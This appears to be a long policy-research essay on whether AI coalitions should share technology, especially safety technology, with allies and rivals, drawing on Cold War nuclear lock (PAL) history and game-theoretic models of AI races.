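Suppose two countries each want ten submarines. Without an alliance, they build twenty in total. If they become allies and can rely on each other's submarines, ten would be enough, but they might build twelve because each spends a little of the money it saved on extra protection. The alliance has still reduced the total number of weapons, so alliances don't always lead to more arms.

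The excluded rival may still feel less safe. Before the alliance, it could hope to face the two countries one at a time, with ten submarines each. Now it faces a combined force of twelve. A rival that plans for the worst will respond to that force, and won't be much reassured that the allies have eight fewer submarines in total.

The effect also depends on what the allies share. Olson and Zeckhauser were writing about protection, which gives an ally a reason to buy fewer weapons of its own, whereas sharing weapons technology can lead it to buy more. The technology makes weapons cheaper or puts new ones within reach. Under AUKUS, Australia is getting nuclear-powered submarines that it could not readily have built by itself, so it may save little there by relying on an ally. With AI, much depends on whether allies get access to a model or the means to train their own, since an ally that can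 train frontier models is another competitor for the excluded state to watch.

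## The case for sharing safety technology with rivals too

The arguments so far assume that a coalition shares all of a dangerous technology with its members and keeps all of it from everyone else. People who hold a third view think allies could keep whatever makes a weapon or an AI model more powerful, but should give even their rivals whatever makes it less likely to go wrong, because a bad enough accident harms everyone. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders in 1962 could have killed a great many Americans, so Americans were safer if Soviet missiles had good locks.

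Sharing safety technology with a rival is in a country's own interest if the reduction in the chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do to that country, is greater than the harm from any extra capability the rival gains. Nobody can estimate these quantities reliably, but the United States has faced this choice several times with nuclear weapons.

### Four attempts to share nuclear safety

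Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews for *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which compares how the United States dealt with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia over technology that makes nuclear weapons safer or more secure. The United States had reason to fear an accident or a theft in all four countries, but it shared much more with the Soviet Union and Russia than with China or Pakistan.

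Ding argues that how safety technology can be shared with a rival depends on how complex it is. If a device is simple, the giver can describe the principle and the recipient's engineers can build their own version without learning how the giver's warheads work. A complex device is bound up with the design of the warhead, so the recipient also needs tacit knowledge from people who have built one. Those people must answer questions without revealing related secrets, which they can do only if the engineers on both sides know each other well enough to judge what is safe to say. That familiarity takes years of contact.

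| Case | Technology | Contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Little needed | The idea passed |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little | Washington did not share it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Washington did not share it |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Years of work between weapons laboratories | The two sides shared technology |

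The explanation is plausible, but four cases can't establish it. Only one of them involved a simple device. Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in more than the amount of contact. For much of the 1990s it was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, and those good terms may have produced both the contact and the sharing.

### How the lock reached Moscow

The permissive action link (PAL) is a simple lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it around 1960, largely because of worries about its weapons in Europe, and soon wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar.

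The case for sharing safety technology with rivals started with a speech that John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Michigan Daily (1962) reported that he discussed restraints the United States could adopt without negotiating, including some meant to prevent a war that began with an unauthorized or unintended firing. McNaughton divided these into administrative safeguards, which forbid an action ("you may not"), and physical ones, which prevent it ("you can not"). His example of the first kind was the two-man rule, under which at least two responsible people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. A permissive action link (PAL) is a physical safeguard, since it stops even two people who have agreed to break the rules.

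American officials then explained the idea to Soviet officials directly, in meetings in 1963. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Ding to give two reasons why this worked. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A speech was also practical because it needed no treaty or vote in Congress, and Moscow didn't have to admit that its own controls were poor.

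RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the PAL story to AI, gives much of the credit to earlier engagement between American and Soviet experts. That seems to fit the 1990s better than 1962, when the Americans mainly needed to convey that such a lock was possible and worth having. It is also unclear how much difference the American effort made, since Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep officers from firing weapons without permission and might have developed coded locks anyway.

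### Why China's requests failed

China asked for the same technology about twenty years later. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes what happened. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He championed cooperation with China, so he is not a neutral source, but he was present for much of it.

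In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who then ran General Atomics, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. PALs are locks, not weapons, and China already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition because it had tested a bomb in 1964.

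The subject came up again in 1994, when Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker that they were interested in collaborating on weapons safety. They had much to gain. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe and had built little safety into the designs. The warheads apparently weren't one-point safe, meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive might set off a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

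Hecker recommended weapons safety as one of four subjects for a joint programme, but the State Department limited the programme at first to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it, and many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. American scientists could no longer follow up freely with the weapons designers they had met, but they hoped to return to weapons safety once the permitted projects had built some trust. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the programme collapsed.

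This partly supports Ding, because by the 1990s American and Chinese engineers lacked the close working relationship that a complex device requires. But politics was a large part of the reason they lacked it. Scientists from Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons programme had been visiting each other since around 1980, and Washington restricted these visits just as they were becoming useful. The refusal in the 1980s was based on legal grounds, not on how well the engineers knew each other.

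The officials who held back also had some reason to be careful. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker that their country needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer. China held a test that same week. According to a later book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test was meant to demonstrate the principles of more advanced warheads, which eventually allowed China to put several on one missile. The test in which China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives came later, in July 1996. The same series of tests produced both safer warheads and more capable ones.

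Cooperation on civilian nuclear material went better. From 1984 the Department of Energy paid for Chinese specialists to train at its laboratories in measuring and tracking nuclear material, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays. Hecker credits these scientists with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. He found safety and security practices at one Beijing institute "lax or non-existent" in 1994, and says they have changed dramatically over some forty visits since. China was also working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so American training was not the only influence. Accounting for nuclear material also mostly serves security rather than safety. Still, the program is good evidence that a rival's specialists can learn careful practice by working alongside the people who developed it.

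### Objections to helping a rival

The objection most relevant to safety is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that PALs would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. If a lock halves each weapon's chance of being fired without authority, but the government responds by keeping three times as many weapons ready to fire, the total risk rises by half.

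However, risk compensation has to be large to cancel the benefit. If the same government had kept only 50% more weapons ready, the total risk would still have fallen by a quarter. The effect probably varies by device, because a lock makes it easier to keep weapons on alert, whereas an insensitive explosive mostly makes a fire or a dropped warhead less dangerous. So risk compensation is a reason to choose carefully what to share, but it doesn't rule out sharing.

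Safety assistance can also look like approval. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against American wishes, and it is not a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Washington had then supplied it with locks, other governments might have concluded that testing a bomb is rewarded with technical help. Supporters of sharing can reply that the weapons existed whether or not Washington approved, and that a state can help secure an arsenal while punishing the country that built it. The objection is much weaker for a rival like the Soviet Union in 1962, since nobody would have taken McNaughton's speech as approval of Soviet missiles.

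Sharing safety technology can also expose the giver's own weaknesses. An engineer who explains how a lock resists tampering also gives some idea of how to defeat it, and the giver may be using the same kind of lock. The recipient, in turn, fears that a foreign device contains a hidden way to disable its weapons. Both problems mostly go away if the giver shares only the principle and the recipient builds its own device, as happened with the Soviet Union. This is much harder with a complex device, because the recipient needs the details.

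Domestic politics may be the hardest obstacle. Hecker's programme dealt with uncontroversial subjects under heavy supervision and had written approval from the State Department, but none of this protected it. The Cox committee first investigated the export of missile and space technology, then widened its inquiry to spying at the nuclear laboratories. Evidence suggested that China had obtained information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. *The New York Times* ran a major story on spying at Los Alamos in March 1999. It admitted in September 2000 that its coverage had fallen short of its standards, but this came too late to help the programme. Supporters of sharing can follow McNaughton in using channels that need little political permission, although this limits them to fairly simple ideas.

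Refusing to share a technology may not keep it from a rival. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If they were right, China got the locks anyway, and the United States had given up the chance to influence how China used them.

### What rivals could share on AI

Sharing safety technology is harder with AI, because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Developers can also use a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks to train a model to help with them. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs,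 which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of this themselves before long, but thinks a technical lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It recommends that American experts start talking to Chinese ones now, mainly about less technical subjects such as risk management and AI incident reporting. The United States might also learn from these talks. In January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

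Bucknall and colleagues look at technical cooperation in more detail. They ask whether joint work in a given area would push forward the world's most advanced AI capabilities, help the rival more than the leader, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They then use these questions to rate four areas.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
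|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements of risk only. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate how much safety each kind of cooperation would produce. They also did not rate how hard each area would be to pass on, which does not always match how risky it is. That difficulty is what separates the simple PAL from the complex one in Ding's study.

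Protocols are the closest to the simple PAL. They are written procedures, such as a company's plan for what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous, or a common definition of an AI incident. Two governments can exchange them on paper and each apply them at home. Protocols are so safe to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For the same reason, they may change less than the PAL did, unless one side has been neglecting something that the other takes for granted.

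Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Some verification technology also resembles the simple PAL. Rivals could develop checking software in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make backdoors harder to hide. They can also agree in advance on what inspectors may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of cameras on surveillance flights. But a device built into AI chips to report on their use is much more like the complex PAL. Its designers may need to know the chip in detail, and it has to withstand tampering by the country that owns the chip. Verification can therefore need years of joint engineering even when it carries little risk.

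Some evaluations, or tests of what a model can and will do, are also safer to share than others. Inspect, a software framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built for running such tests, is probably safe to share, and so are tests for false or biased answers. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are closer to the complex PAL, because they draw on secret knowledge and on skill in getting the most out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. Such an instruction is as useful to anyone who wants a better model as it is to a tester looking for the worst a model can do.

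Infrastructure is the most complex safety technology to share with rivals. Engineers from both sides would have to jointly build and run an international computing cluster for safety research, and somebody could use the same computers to train a more dangerous model.

American and Chinese AI researchers start with more contact than their nuclear counterparts had. They work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers than any other country, though most of those papers have no foreign author. The two governments have had much less contact. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the main results of that contact were one official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Ding is right about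 complex technology, the research contacts are worth protecting even while they produce little, because governments can't create them quickly in a crisis.

### Four questions that divide the three views

Sharing safety technology with rivals is compatible with a tight alliance that keeps everything else to itself, and also with no alliance at all. The choice among the three views depends largely on four questions:

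1. **Does a larger lead make a race safer?** Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's case for a coalition relies on this. The answer also matters for safety technology, because RAND's case for keeping technical insights from China assumes that a few months' lead is worth protecting.
2. **Do excluded rivals speed up?** The case against blocs depends on it. Supporters of a coalition can accept some acceleration, provided the coalition stays far enough ahead. People who want to share safety technology should worry about it too, since a rival in a hurry may not use a safety measure that slows it down.
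3. **What do allies do when the supplier cuts them off?** Steady access can prevent a hurried extra programme only if the ally would otherwise build one. China was once such an ally. The Soviet Union stopped helping its bomb programme in the late 1950s, and China tested a bomb in 1964 anyway.
4. **Does safety practice travel with the technology?** Supporters of sharing with allies need partners to pick up careful habits along with the hardware. Supporters of sharing with rivals are counting on something harder, which is for safety practice to travel without the rest of the technology, between countries that distrust each other.

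## Does a larger lead make a race safer?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a coalition that is well ahead to use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Their critics expect the excluded rival to race harder. Both predictions are about how competitors react to one another, which economists and political scientists have studied with mathematical models of such races. These models show what has to be true for a lead to make a race safer, though they can't predict how the United States or China will behave.

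### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

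A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its payoff from winning is at most about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners is therefore not worthwhile as long as

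(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If its lead, Δ, is no greater than *e*, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, which leaves a 1 − Δ/*e* chance of disaster. With a larger lead, it can maintain complete safety. The average lead in a race between *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), provided *µ* is no greater than *e*.

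Less enmity always makes this race safer, and so does a higher *µ*, meaning skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

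The model assumes that the leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, so the leader spends its whole lead on precautions and none on military advantage. Under that assumption, the formula Δ/*e* seems to support Aschenbrenner, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety.

### What happens when two allies merge

The same formula can show what a coalition changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading country has a capability of 0.50, the second-place team has 0.38, the third-place team has 0.32, and enmity is 0.6 between every pair. The leader is ahead by 0.12, so it chooses a safety level of 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

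Now the leader merges with an ally, either the second-place or the third-place team. Each step in the table adds one change to the earlier ones.

| Change | Chance of disaster if the ally was second | Chance of disaster if the rival was second |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 80% | 80% |
| The allies merge but become no more capable | 70% | 80% |
| Pooling adds 0.06 to their capability | 60% | 70% |
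| Enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 70% | 77.5% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 76% | 82% |

Reducing the number of teams helps only if the ally was the leader's closest competitor. If the rival was already second, the merger alone leaves the lead at 0.12. Pooling helps in both cases because it widens the lead.

Safety is the lead divided by enmity, so the merger makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. When the rival was second, the merger raised the lead by half, from 0.12 to 0.18, so a rise in enmity by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, would cancel the gain. When the ally was second, the merger doubled the lead. Enmity can't double from 0.6 because the model caps it at 1, so in that case the merger always makes the race safer.

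The averages show the same trade-off. When *µ* and *e* are both 0.6, the chance of disaster is 75% with three teams and about 67% with two. With two teams, it returns to 75% if enmity (*e*) rises by a third, to 0.8.

These figures probably overstate the merger's benefit, because the model assumes that allies resent each other's success as much as a rival's. Suppose enmity between the allies was only 0.2 to begin with. An ally in second place would then limit the leader's safety level only to 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, but the hostile team in third place would limit it to 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. The chance of disaster would be 70% both before and after the merger. So a coalition of countries that already trust each other helps mainly by adding capability, because removing a friendly competitor reduces the risk very little.

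Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology and merging projects can reduce enmity. That is plausible for the countries that take part, but an excluded rival may well become more hostile.

### The laggard that gambles

In that model the laggard never wins when capabilities are known, so it never causes a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), it can. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, moving through three levels of knowledge, and in each period they can wait or try to deploy it. A state runs a high risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build, and a lower risk if it holds back by one level. At the third level the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's by *e*, which is always less than 1.

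Catching up can make a laggard less dangerous. In one numerical case, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, while holding back by one level carries a 1% risk. A laggard at the first level can deploy only the basic version, at 11% risk. If it reaches the second level, it can deploy something equally capable at 1% risk.

The laggard's decision to gamble depends on how hostile it is and how well the basic version works. A hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning will take the 11% risk, because waiting probably means losing, and this makes a gap more dangerous than a tie. A laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind to win even by gambling, prefers to wait, which makes a gap safer than a tie. The leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

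So a larger lead doesn't guarantee safety. It helps if it leaves the rival with no realistic chance of winning, but a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may be worse than no lead. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, states choose between racing and pausing. Both race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe. With a wider gap, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps racing to overtake it.

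An extension of Stafford and colleagues' model to three states is closer to a race involving an alliance. If a leader shares its knowledge with one ally, a race with one leader and two laggards becomes a race with two leaders and one laggard. Their numerical examples suggest that this can be the safest arrangement when both enmity and the performance of the basic version are moderate. When either is fairly low, a single leader is safer. When both are high, the race is safest if all three states are level, which would mean sharing with the rival too. However, the ally in these examples is just as hostile as the rival, so the examples may overstate the danger of helping it.

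Other countries could respond to a laggard that is ready to gamble by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues discuss both options but don't recommend either as a general policy. They think reducing enmity may work better.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The same model also gives a precise version of risk compensation, which American officials worried about when they considered giving Pakistan nuclear locks. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), the states' behaviour depends on the risk of deploying at the limit of their knowledge:

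| Risk of deploying at the limit | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits |
| Above about 20% | The leader also waits, and both use a more cautious version if they draw level |

Suppose researchers reduce the risk that an attempt causes disaster from 21% to 16%. Both states then start making attempts they would previously have avoided, so the total chance of disaster rises. The risk has to fall well below 16% before the world is better off. States that are more hostile to each other are less likely to react this way, because they may already be deploying the most powerful version they have. If so, sharing a safety improvement makes disaster less likely.

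Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety technique until it reduces the risk by a lot. This complicates the case for sharing safety technology with rivals, because most improvements are partial. The conclusion doesn't apply to techniques that a rival would use without deploying anything new, such as a better procedure for reporting accidents.

### What each side knows

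A coalition also has to decide how much to reveal about its progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revised Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck. If the two states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂ (capability minus safety, as before), state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how reliably the better performer wins. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 88% when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

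Revealing capabilities gives states less reason to compete if they learn they are far apart, but may lead them to cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In one simulated race between very hostile states, openness was safer when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises towards the end. A coalition might therefore reduce risk by being open early on, but increase it by showing a rival late in the race how close they are.

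They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the danger of openness is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch showed Washington that the space race was close. Both examples only illustrate the theory, and other explanations fit them too.

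Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful opponent. If this model is right, leading democracies are less careful than Amodei expects when an autocracy is close behind.

### Paying a rival to stay out

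A leader could also try to persuade the laggard to stop by offering it a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022) study one such deal in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader shares some of its ordinary AI discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up research that might lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance of power. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends and they race.

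The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. The leader is sure to finish first, and only one country is running experiments that could harm both. For the bargain to hold, the laggard must be far enough behind to prefer help to racing, while the leader must still be worried enough about the laggard to keep its promise. The gaps at which both conditions hold depend on how valuable ordinary AI discoveries are:

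| Value of ordinary discoveries | Gap at which the two can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Low | Any sufficiently large gap; a laggard that is very far behind may drop out even without a deal |
| Middling, with high stakes in winning | Only a middle range, neither too small nor too large |
| Very high | None |

In one of the intermediate cases, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it expects to win anyway.

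The bargain can also fail because too little is at stake. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in that example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader no longer cared enough to offer one.

Offering a laggard cash to stay out of the race sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the laggard can still return to the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the agreement. Some, but not all, of these bargains survive even if the leader can't detect secret research by the laggard.

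The same logic applies to allies that give up their own projects in return for access, as the outer members of Aschenbrenner's coalition would. An ally that could never build the technology itself has little leverage if the leader stops sharing. The model also assumes that a discovery the leader has tested is safe for the laggard to use. This is a strong assumption because it requires the laggard to adopt safe practices along with the technology.

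### When safety research reaches the rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines what happens if the rival can learn from the leader's safety research. The leader starts six months ahead in a period when AI speeds up AI research. The rival advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge from the leader. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the rival's progress.

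If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and slows down, so a six-month lead allows a pause of 12 months before the follower catches up. If the follower had been keeping pace entirely through its own research, the same lead would allow only six months. Aschenbrenner's warning that a two-month lead is too short for a coalition to pause for six months may therefore be a little too pessimistic if its rival mostly copies. Halving the rate of diffusion through better protection against copying lengthens the possible pause from 12 months to about 15.

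The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. If the leader's AI can end the danger from both programmes, for example by defending against the follower's AI, a 12-month pause spent on safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower carries on, a pause reduces the risk much less unless the follower also becomes safer.

| Leader's policy, if the follower carries on | Follower uses its own safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
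|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 99% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 94% | 47% |
| Slow down throughout and do more safety research | 90% | 35% |

These figures are chances of catastrophe, and they are very high because Gan borrows a pessimistic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the leader's full-speed development alone carries a 75% risk. Gan treats the numbers as illustrative, and the comparisons between them matter more than their size. Neither the leader's pause nor the transfer of safety knowledge reduces the risk much alone, but together they halve it. The leader has to slow down to learn more about safety, and the follower has to use what the leader learned.

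The timing of a slowdown also matters. A rule that holds the leader's monthly risk below a ceiling raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, even if the danger ends when the leader finishes. The rule slows the leader mostly at the end, when both countries' systems are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up.

Gan also considers an agreement under which both countries pause research but continue to acquire computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed research would catch up. The other country would have less time to respond and would need more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile until about month 19. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, cooperation remains worthwhile until about month 25, because the pause is safer and both countries have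 more to lose by ending it.

Gan's result is good support for sharing safety research with rivals, but it assumes that the follower's behaviour is fixed in advance. The follower doesn't speed up when the leader excludes it, or take more risks when its technology becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues' model shows that this extra risk-taking could turn a small safety improvement into a loss. Gan's result is therefore most convincing for a follower that is already going as fast as it can.

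### What the models leave out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, acknowledges that treating the race as a two-player contest leaves out private companies and smaller states. Most of these models have the same problem. When two allies merge in the worked example, they become one team with one safety level and one view of the rival. Real allies would disagree about when to pause, how much risk to accept and what to do with the winnings. An ally that left in protest would take its capability with it, which could undo the gain from pooling just when the coalition wanted to use its lead.

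The models also mostly omit leaks. Diffusion in Gan's model covers some of them, but its rate doesn't rise when the leader brings in more partners. In the worked example, the allies that gained 0.06 from pooling were 0.18 ahead of the second-place rival and had a 70% chance of disaster. If a careless partner lets the rival steal enough to halve that lead, safety falls to 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 and the chance of disaster rises to 85%, above the 80% before pooling.

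Leaving out companies is a serious omission for AI, because they decide how fast to develop their models unless a government stops them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei and other company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. They risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The leading firm may race some distance past that point and then pause until safety knowledge or its competitor catches up.

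The firms care about profits, so they may accept a lot of risk. Let *r* be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of their top speed. Keeping pace with safety is better for them than racing forever only if the hazard from racing is at least (1 − *g*)*r*. For illustration, if profits would grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half of top speed, the hazard would have to be about 10% a year before the firms did better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms might settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do.

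Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its competitor notices. The same problem affects a coalition of allies. Its governments might all agree to use their lead for safety work, but they would still need to see what their own companies were building.

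## Did excluding the Soviet Union start the nuclear arms race?

Whether an excluded rival speeds up its own program depends partly on what its leaders know and when they learn it, which historians can establish fairly well for the atomic bomb. Britain and the United States built the bomb together during the Second World War and kept it from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. Soviet intelligence learned of the work in 1941, but Stalin didn't make a Soviet bomb a priority until August 1945. Anyone who argues that exclusion drives arms races has to explain that delay.

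### How the bomb became a joint project

Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. That autumn the Tizard mission gave the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact and powerful radar possible, without first bargaining for anything in return. A British committee code-named MAUD checked Frisch and Peierls's argument and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the American science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt on the report that October, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea.

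The Americans shared less with Britain once they took the lead. By late 1942 some in Washington thought the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share as little as it could. In December Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only what it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Quebec Agreement*. By early 1943 the British were getting very little. The Americans suspected that Britain mainly wanted the information for its post-war industry, and talks in London cleared this up only in July.

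Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over a largely American weapon. Neither government could give information to a third party unless the other agreed. Britain also gave up any postwar industrial or commercial advantage beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would run the collaboration and settle disputes.

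The committee's members and their technical advisers could exchange everything, and other scientists could exchange ideas freely with people working on the same part of the problem. But the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design, construction and operation of the large plants. Most of the work was making uranium and plutonium for the bomb in those plants, so Britain had the least access to the part of the project where tacit knowledge probably mattered most.

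The agreement contains a security standard, its rule about third parties, but no safety standard. That rule made openness harder because the United States could no longer tell the Soviet Union about the bomb without Britain's consent.

Britain gave its research to the United States, and a large team of British and Canadian scientists moved there. Peierls led a group at Los Alamos that worked on the theory of implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The State Department official R. Gordon Arneson records in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the British and American governments also set up a Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium together. Britain was still clearly the junior partner. Its most important contribution was probably the MAUD report, which gave the Americans good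 reason to think a bomb was possible before they had committed much money.

### Bohr's proposal

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and advised the Manhattan Project, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and starting to negotiate international control of atomic energy. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He did not work out how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

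In September 1944 two other advisers, Bush and his colleague James Conant, similarly warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They suggested sharing the science with all countries and keeping only the manufacturing and military details secret.

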